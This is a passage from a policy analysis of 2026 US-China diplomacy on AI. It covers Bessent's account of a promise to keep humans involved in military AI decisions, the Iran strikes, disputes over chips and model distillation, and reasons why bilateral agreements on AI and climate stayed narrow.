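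The next day, back in the United States, Bessent told CNBC about a promise that the Chinese account does not contain. AsiaOne, carrying a Reuters report, quotes him describing it in three ways:

- humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions";
- no major military operation should start "without a human being involved".

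China has not publicly confirmed this promise. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with it but concerns AI in general. He had said much the same in September, and no one read that as a commitment about weapons. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the promise would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Beijing hasn't denied Bessent's account either. His announcement of the AI talks in May proved accurate, and China confirmed it within days. The White House's claim in September that both leaders had adopted the term "super intelligence" was only partly right. Most likely, Trump and Xi discussed the matter and agreed in broad terms, and Bessent made the agreement sound firmer than it was.

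None of the promises of 2026 rests on a joint text about AI, but the support for them differs.

| Promise | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, 2024: human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | White House readout | Two foreign ministry accounts with the same phrase |
| Beijing, May 2026: talks on AI | Bessent's remarks | Spokesperson's confirmation |
| Washington, September 2026: dialogue and incident channel | White House fact sheet | State Council text in nearly the same words |
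| Shenzhen, November 2026: humans involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview | None |

The Shenzhen promise is much broader than the Lima sentence. The Lima sentence covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which one person makes and no country has made since 1945. Bessent's first version of the Shenzhen promise covers every military decision that involves AI, from choosing a target to routing a supply truck, and armies make thousands of these a day.

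The Shenzhen promise is also vaguer than the Lima sentence. It does not define "major", and commanders could disagree about whether a single missile strike qualifies. "Involved" is a weaker requirement than "control", because an officer who watches a screen while software fires is involved in some sense. The Lima negotiators took more than a year to agree on their sentence, while Bessent worded the Shenzhen promise three different ways in one interview.

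Both countries had already accepted much of this. A 2023 Pentagon directive required weapons to let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined these as weapons that nobody could stop once they had started, which would cover hardly any planned weapon.

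Neither country had wanted to make such promises in a larger group. In February 2026, governments met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible military AI, after those in The Hague and Seoul. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its declaration, which affirmed human responsibility for weapons that use AI and called for clear chains of command. Reuters reported that the United States and China both declined to endorse it. This was a change of policy for the United States, which had endorsed the documents from both earlier summits. If Bessent's account is right, Trump accepted from Xi nine months later a principle close to the one the United States had declined to endorse in A Coruña.

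### What the promise would have changed in Iran

The war in Iran is a recent test of how much the Shenzhen promise would require. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI to sort surveillance data and suggest targets, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

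American officials say people made the decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded US forces in the region, said in March that humans would always have the final say on what to shoot and when. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June, according to The Next Web, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike.

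A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared the work without a break, each would have had a little over 14 minutes to check a target. Planners had probably chosen many of the targets before the war and could have spent far longer checking those. Targets they added during the fighting may have had much less time.

The American attack would have complied with every version of the promise Bessent gave. Trump ordered the war, so a human launched the major operation. By the American account, an officer also approved each strike, so a human was involved in the smaller decisions too. Press reports citing US officials blame the Minab strike on outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. If they are right, whoever approved it had formal but not effective control. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, and Palantir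 says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

A promise could have helped in Minab only if it regulated the work done before the approval. It might have required the system to show the age of each piece of intelligence, or a second officer to check every site near a school or hospital. Bessent mentioned "other safeguards" on CNBC without describing them.

The promise would forbid a system that finds and attacks targets without any human approval. A war as fast as the one in Iran creates pressure to build such a system, because human approval is the slowest step. The pressure would be greater in a war over Taiwan, where both sides would have AI and each would fear that the other's was faster. The promise would have some value there if China accepted it. But the narrower versions would still let an officer launch a swarm of drones that choose their own targets, because a human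 was involved at the start.

### Copied models and rented chips

The two governments fought over AI technology throughout the talks. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He in New York, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba were among the six.

Distillation means training one model on the output of a stronger one. A company sends the stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This costs much less than developing the same ability from scratch. The practice is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing products.

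In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered it the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one cause among several.

Existing export controls restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent time on the same chips in data centres abroad. On 16 November the Commerce Department moved to close this gap by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

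It could hurt Chinese laboratories badly. Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost such access entirely. China can still buy Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, with a licence. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they wanted to develop their own chips. He thought they were "probably many years behind" in doing so.

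He also argued that the rivalry would not affect the agreement on military AI. He was probably right about that promise, since neither country loses chips or customers by requiring a human to launch an operation. The argument is weaker for the rest of his agenda, because officials who compare methods for testing models reveal something about what those models can do. The US government accuses Chinese companies of copying American models, and Bessent calls some Chinese models "dangerous", so his officials have reason to share very little.

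China suspended climate talks in 2022 and arms control talks in 2024 over Taiwan, but it did not publicly cancel the AI talks over the chip rule. In September, its foreign ministry had called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

### The missing round and the Miami summit

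It is unclear whether the November round took place. Neither government had announced a date by 17 November, and neither appears to have reported a meeting since then. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange that the White House promised "by November". Officials may also have met privately. If they did not meet at all, the dialogue missed its first deadline, which the presidents had set two months earlier.

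Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne reports that they have yet to settle the tariff cuts on about $30 billion of each other's goods and the future of the trade truce, which may leave little time for AI. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any new text on AI would probably come from the two governments alone.

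In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to draw up an action plan for what both now call a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", and the plan could put in writing the promise that Bessent described. But as of 3 December, Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun. Those controls would give Xi a new complaint to raise in Miami.

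## Why the agreements stayed narrow

The United States and China have made no legally binding promises directly to each other on climate or AI, and most of the promises they have made require little of either side. The table covers the four questions for each case.

| Question | Climate announcement, 2014 | Geneva talks, 2024 | Lima sentence, 2024 | AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a side promise something new? | Yes: China's first peak date and a faster American cut | No, apart from holding the meeting | China did; the United States did not | Yes: an incident channel, and perhaps a rule on military AI |
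| Did conduct change? | Yes in the UN talks; doubtful at home | No sign of it | Outsiders cannot tell | Not visibly so far |
| Did the promise last? | China's did; the American one did not | No second round | Neither side has disowned it | Too early to say |
| Did it lead to a further agreement? | Yes: the Paris Agreement | Perhaps the Lima sentence | None so far | The promise to talk led to the incident channel |

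The agreements are narrow in different ways. The 2014 targets covered most of both countries' emissions but required little that the governments had not already planned. The Lima sentence covers a single decision. The Shenzhen promise might cover every military use of AI, but nobody has published what it requires. An explanation therefore has to address both why the governments left so much out and why they asked so little of themselves on the points they included.

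### The Senate

A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator is present, and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s. If this were the main obstacle to binding agreements, presidents would sign them when they had the votes and make joint statements when they did not. American climate policy fits that pattern. Obama chose targets he could set without Congress, and the understanding on HFCs became law once enough senators supported it.

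The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits HFCs, was the first climate treaty the Senate had approved in decades (Algya, 2022, *The Kigali Amendment*). Its supporters presented it as a way to beat China. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, said that American exports would increase "while China will lose out" (Congressional Record, 2022). The Senate also declared that China is not a developing country and required the Secretary of State to propose removing it from the Montreal Protocol's list of such countries. An understanding between Obama and Xi thus became American law partly because senators could vote for it as a blow to China.

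American chemical companies already sold the substitutes that the amendment would push other countries to buy. An AI treaty would need a similar appeal, which is hard to imagine because a limit on the most advanced models would fall hardest on the American companies that make them.

The Senate's two-thirds rule explains much less about AI than about climate. The Lima sentence needed no vote, yet it took more than a year to negotiate. A month after Lima, Congress passed a law on human control that also covered carrying out a president's nuclear order, so American legislators were willing to go further than the two presidents had. China has no equivalent of the Senate, yet it refused legally binding targets at Copenhagen. The two-thirds rule accounts for the legal form of the promises but not their content, since a president can put almost anything into a joint statement.

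### What outsiders can check

A government takes less risk in making a promise if it can check whether the other side is keeping its own. This would lead to more specific promises about things that are easier to observe, and the texts roughly follow that pattern. The 2014 climate announcement contains percentages and years, while the AI texts contain no figures.

Some American critics conclude that the United States should talk to China about AI but sign nothing. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, notes that outsiders could measure a navy in tons, but the number of parameters in an AI model (the values it learns in training) is a poor guide to its ability. A laboratory that broke an AI treaty would look just like one that kept it. The paper cites two earlier treaties as warnings. The United States and Britain planned their fleets around the limits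 in a 1922 naval treaty, and Japan withdrew from the treaty system in 1934. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

The naval example is a poor comparison because Japan left openly. Biological weapons are a closer parallel, but the United States lost less there than it seems. Richard Nixon had given up biological weapons in 1969, three years before the Biological Weapons Convention, because his advisers thought the country did not need them. A government loses little by making a promise that nobody can check if it would have kept to it anyway.

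Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander, writing for Brookings, interpret the Lima sentence as two promises that did not depend on each other, and say that the two sides negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. That would explain the sentence's scope rather well, because both leaders were certain to keep the final decision on nuclear use for themselves, but neither could be sure how much software their warning centres would need in ten years. However, the length of the negotiations suggests that the two sides bargained over more than timing, and they left out the wider American wording, which also covered informing and carrying out a decision.

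During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, he and Obama made promises about both climate and hacking. Each said that his government would not knowingly support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent of" helping its companies. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, calls this agreement short-lived and unenforceable, since neither side trusted the other to judge intent. The climate statement from the same visit anticipated parts of the Paris Agreement, which was adopted less than three months later. The leaders and the state of the relationship were the same in both cases, so the difference must lie in the subjects. How visible each subject is may not explain the difference, because a government is also tempted to cheat when a stolen design would give its companies an advantage over the other country's.

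The difficulty of checking also does not explain why the governments left out the parts of AI that they could check, such as large data centres. These use as much power as a town and depend on chips whose sales Washington already tries to track. Some specialists have proposed that both countries declare their computing capacity. Kimmel warns that China may regard such proposals as a covert way to contain it, and he notes that China is reluctant to offer the openness that arms control requires. A government can also break a commitment that others are able to check, as the American emissions figures for 2025 show.

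### The wish to keep a lead

Climate change harms both countries, whichever of them emits more. In AI, each government believes that the leader will gain power over the other, so even a limit that slows both equally can look like a loss to the country that is ahead. Governments that believe this can be expected to accept only promises that don't reduce their advantage.

In September 2026, Trump said he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership, ChinaTechNews reported. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the Shenzhen promise had "nothing to do with competition", but he also said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

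Chinese specialists distrust American motives. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Beijing at first saw the warnings about Anthropic's Mythos model as hype or a pretext for denying China access to it. Chinese officials then began to worry that American companies would have powerful hacking tools while Chinese telecoms and logistics networks were vulnerable. This fear gave Beijing a reason to talk about misuse, though Lee adds that Beijing also wants to develop AI agents quickly.

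Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai argues that in such talks China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone, according to a summary in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She also thinks that the harder each country tries to protect itself by staying ahead, the less secure both may become. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Washington is torn between protecting its lead and letting its companies sell second-tier chips to China.

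Many Americans are equally suspicious of China. Kimmel reports that one vocal group of policymakers thinks China concedes little in direct talks and drags them out to preserve the status quo. He compares AI to nuclear weapons, where China appears to be building towards parity because it does not want to negotiate from behind. A working group of the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, an American think tank, is suspicious of both governments. Its report, NCAFP (2026), attributes the current calm to each government's wish to prepare for the next round of competition, the United States by finding other sources of rare earths and China by replacing American technology.

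The wish to lead explains why neither government offered to slow down, but it does not explain why they have done so little on measures that would barely help a rival compete. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, and says that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it. The incident channel would not make either country's models more capable, yet the governments have not said what would trigger an alert.

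Rivalry between the two countries is only one source of the pressure to develop AI quickly. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, observes that Silicon Valley leaders often cite China as the reason they cannot slow down, though the fiercest pressure seems to come from one another. If so, an agreement with Beijing would leave much of the race in place. Competition can even help an agreement, as it did in the Senate's vote on HFCs.

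### Taiwan, chips and other quarrels

Chinese officials openly tie cooperation on single issues to the wider relationship with the United States. When Wang Yi warned Kerry in September 2021 that climate cooperation could not remain an oasis, he also urged the United States to stop "containing and suppressing China all over the world" (Xinhua (2021)). Kerry wanted to treat climate as a "stand-alone issue", which Wang firmly rejected, according to the South China Morning Post. Wang repeated the point more gently when Kerry returned in July 2023, calling him an "old friend" (Hong Kong Free Press (2023)). Beijing now describes the AI dialogue in similar terms, with a spokesperson calling it "integral" to a stable relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

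American specialists mostly want to keep AI safety talks separate from export controls. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials offer safety measures only in exchange for chips, because a government that adopts safety measures as a concession will carry them out half-heartedly. MacCarthy and Schonander want separate talks on export controls and say Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

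American conduct also looks like linkage from Beijing. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University sees a contradiction in Washington's wish to discuss shared dangers with China while expanding sanctions and export controls against it. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she asks both governments to avoid new restrictions just before a round of talks. She also criticises China for never publishing a clear agenda, which has left the United States to propose most of the topics.

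Quarrels between the two countries did not decide whether they reached agreements, since the 2014 announcement came in a tense period. In May of that year, while Stern and Xie were negotiating in secret, the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies, and China suspended a joint working group on cyber security. The same month, a Chinese oil rig in disputed waters of the South China Sea set off clashes with Vietnam. Stern told the U.S.-China Dialogue Podcast that such conflicts continued throughout his time as envoy. From his first meeting with Xie in 2009, he had presented climate as a possible "positive pillar" of a difficult relationship. On this view, quarrels give leaders a reason to cooperate on something else.

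The Lima sentence fits the explanation just as poorly, because China had stopped the arms control talks over Taiwan four months earlier. *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang 2024) reports that Beijing had rejected an American offer of another round. *China Suspended Nuclear Arms Control Talks With the US. Here's Why* (Kulacki 2024) argues that the foreign ministry's full explanation, and the disappointing results of earlier meetings between experts, point to motives besides Taiwan. If Beijing already saw little use in the talks, it could gain by ending them in protest.

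Linkage may still affect how detailed the agreements are. China usually responds to an affront by suspending working-level talks, as it did after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Once tempers cool, the presidents meet again and can still issue a sentence or two. But specialists would need many meetings to agree on a threshold for AI alerts or rules for warning systems, and China cancels those meetings. This would produce a series of short leaders' statements with little detail, which is what the AI cases look like.

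### The people at the table

Stern and Xie dealt with each other for seven years. Stern describes the work as drilling for "bedrock", meaning that each kept asking until he knew what the other's government really would never accept. Stern's authority also mattered. Early on, Chinese officials wanted to know whether he spoke for the president or would be overruled. Hillary Clinton had placed him high in the seating order on her first trip to Beijing, partly to answer that question.

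The AI talks have had no such pair. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, meaning that the officials who can test AI models are not the ones with power. The main American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has voluntary agreements with the leading laboratories and cannot block a model's release. In April 2026 the White House removed the center's new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. Several Chinese ministries and regulators work on AI policy, but none is clearly responsible for judging the risks of the most advanced models.

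The Asia Society's analysis attributes the end of the Geneva channel mainly to its staff, who it says were generalist diplomats and White House officials. Other accounts instead describe the Americans as technical experts and the Chinese as diplomats. Trump's election is a simpler explanation, since his team had no interest in continuing Biden's dialogue. But an election can more easily end a channel that no permanent office runs. Bessent's role may create the same weakness again, because the Treasury has few AI staff. R Street, which criticised China for sending diplomats to Geneva, thinks the Treasury should not set technical rules for AI safety.

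The climate talks show that experienced negotiators can find the limits of an agreement quickly, but their governments set those limits. Stern and Xie were already working together in 2009, when Copenhagen nearly collapsed. In 2014, Stern still could not move the date for China's emissions peak, which the party leadership had fixed. Kerry and Xie knew the subject as well as anyone in 2021, but their Glasgow declaration contained no new emissions figure.

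The longest-running contacts on AI are unofficial. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, counts twelve rounds so far of talks between Brookings and Tsinghua University. The talks continued through the pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president, and produced a shared glossary of AI terms for national security. Li contrasts them with the official climate talks, which depended on presidential support and shrank when Trump withdrew his. The unofficial talks lasted because they didn't need government approval, but this also means that governments don't have to use their results, which partly weakens Li's hopes for them. Li notes that the American standards agency has no procedure for considering the glossary.

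### A treaty waiting for the text

By 2014 the UN climate process had asked every country for a target before the Paris conference, so neither government could put off choosing one for long. Bilateral meetings added further deadlines. Stern says the Strategic and Economic Dialogue served as the "action-forcing event" each summer because officials needed something new to announce.

The UN process also gave negotiators a place to use what the two governments had agreed. Delegates in Peru could copy a sentence from the announcement because they were writing a decision on the same subject. The HFC understanding is a clearer example. The Montreal Protocol already had binding schedules, later dates for developing countries and a fund to help them, so Obama and Xi only had to agree to extend it to another group of gases.

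AI has no comparable treaty process, so any wording Trump and Xi agree on has no treaty text to go into and no deadline for action. Li adds that AI also lacks a mature scientific body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports gave climate negotiators a common account of the danger.

The United States and China have no common AI treaty partly because each wants to lead. Beijing wants global rules for AI, and Washington refuses them, partly to spare its own companies. In October 2026 Wang Yi said the two countries should "jointly discuss globally-applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Each government has also backed its own initiative. Xiao notes that some in Washington see the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, launched in Shanghai, as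 China's response to Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains.

A standing process helps governments that already want an agreement to make it larger, but it doesn't guarantee an ambitious one. The Copenhagen climate conference had a treaty, a deadline and more than a hundred national leaders, and it produced an accord that the conference would not adopt. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has regular review conferences. Three Western powers submitted their paper on human control to one of those conferences in 2022, but China did not accept a shorter version until Lima, and then from Biden alone. The summits on military AI also meet regularly, but neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed the latest declaration.

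### Whether narrow is better

Supporters of small agreements argue that a rival can accept them without trust. Sheehan recommends what he calls "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer for its own reasons and the two compare methods. American officials could not take a Chinese assurance at face value, but he thinks a long technical conversation would show whether Chinese officials had thought seriously about a danger. Americans would gain some confidence in those officials' understanding, though not in their intentions. This would help in a race, because leaders who know nothing about a rival's precautions tend to assume there are none.

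Some Chinese specialists also prefer to begin with small steps. In the same digest that quotes Cai, Xiao calls a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommends narrow subjects where the two countries' interests overlap. In her own article, she suggests naming emergency contacts in each government first, then building a fuller crisis system. Her colleague Sun Chenghao proposes that other nuclear powers adopt the Lima sentence, and that the United States and China add detailed methods for assessing risk and agree on red lines.

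Kimmel asked 13 specialists which subjects could survive tension between the two countries. Seven were former American officials who had taken part in talks with China, and six came from unofficial talks or AI safety work. They rated 12 subjects from 1 to 5 for chance of progress and importance. The former officials gave only two subjects a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to repair security holes in open-source software. The other six were more hopeful about almost every subject. Kimmel drew the panel from his own contacts and their referrals, so the results are only a rough guide.

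Small promises can lead to broader agreements. Obama and Xi's 2013 understanding on HFCs led to a treaty amendment within three years and a Senate vote to ratify it within nine. The 2024 Lima sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons has not led to a broader agreement in two years. The successful cases could build on a larger treaty, so they do not show that a small promise will expand without one.

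Speed is another difficulty. If the incident channel took as long to become American law as the HFC understanding did, it would become law in 2035. According to the Asia Society's analysis, even a flexible set of technical exchanges will take at least one or two years to build. Brookings recounts that Anthropic released a version of Mythos with safeguards only two months after restricting the model. Sheehan concedes that his approach may not be enough and that the two countries would then have to change it quickly.

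Others want a harder agenda from the start. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called on the two governments to use their September talks to discuss how fast companies develop the most advanced models. The think tank also proposed that they define urgent safety concerns and share research. The governments set up the incident channel but announced no agreement on pace.

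The worry is that small promises will replace harder ones, because leaders who get credit for a brief pledge have less reason to negotiate a detailed agreement. Kimmel notes that both governments may want to talk without acting. A dialogue gives them something to announce after a difficult summit, makes them look responsible and can delay binding rules. Bessent called the Shenzhen promise one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, though nobody had explained how it would work.

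There is little evidence that small promises have displaced larger ones. Showing this would require a serious larger proposal that a government dropped because it had a smaller one. The boldest known AI bargain, which would have traded chips for safety commitments, failed in 2024 because Washington rejected it outright. Singer thinks Washington should reject it again, and calls a broad truce in AI competition neither realistic nor desirable. Mandatory climate cuts were also unacceptable to both governments before 2014. Small promises may still do harm by making the public think the governments have dealt with a danger when they have only mentioned it. That harm is greatest where nobody can see what the governments do next, as with nuclear warning systems.

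### How much so few cases can show

The next table shows whether the conditions behind the six explanations were present in each case, with the HFC understanding added as a separate case. Some entries are matters of judgement.

| Condition | Climate, 2014 | HFCs, 2013–2016 | Geneva, 2024 | Lima, 2024 | AI talks, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate willing to approve a treaty | No | Yes, by 2022 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
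| Outsiders able to check a promise | Largely | Largely | Hardly | Hardly | Hardly |
| A strict promise might cost a technological lead | Little | Little | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Serious quarrel under way | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negotiators with years of shared work | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Treaty process ready to use the result | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

The United States and China had a serious dispute in every case, so disputes alone cannot explain why some agreements went further than others. The climate cases had visible emissions, experienced negotiators and a treaty process, while the AI cases mostly lacked all three. Because these factors occurred together, the cases cannot show which of them made agreement on climate easier, or whether all three were needed.

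Comparing similar cases can also mislead. Between Geneva and the 2026 talks, Mythos alarmed both governments, and Trump and Xi began meeting every few months. The table omits both facts and shows only a change of negotiators, which might suggest that Bessent and He Lifeng's experience of trade talks produced the incident channel. Earlier talks also influenced later ones, because officials remembered them and sometimes reused their wording.

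Failed negotiations are probably missing from the record. The 2014 talks stayed secret for nine months, and if Xi had declined in September, outsiders might never have heard of them. One side may have privately refused other proposals, on AI or anything else. A study of the known cases will therefore make agreement look easier than it is.

The evidence is also lopsided. Stern, Podesta and Sullivan have described their negotiations at length. Xie gave some interviews, in which he credits China with more of the initiative in 2014 than they do. The Chinese officials who went to Geneva have said very little in public, so most accounts of what they wanted come from their American counterparts.

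Later events will help in judging these explanations, though a success would be more informative than a failure. If the two governments agree on what counts as an AI incident and start using the channel without a treaty process, with new negotiators and during a dispute over chips, none of those conditions can be an absolute barrier. If the channel stays unused, any of the explanations except the one about the Senate could account for it.
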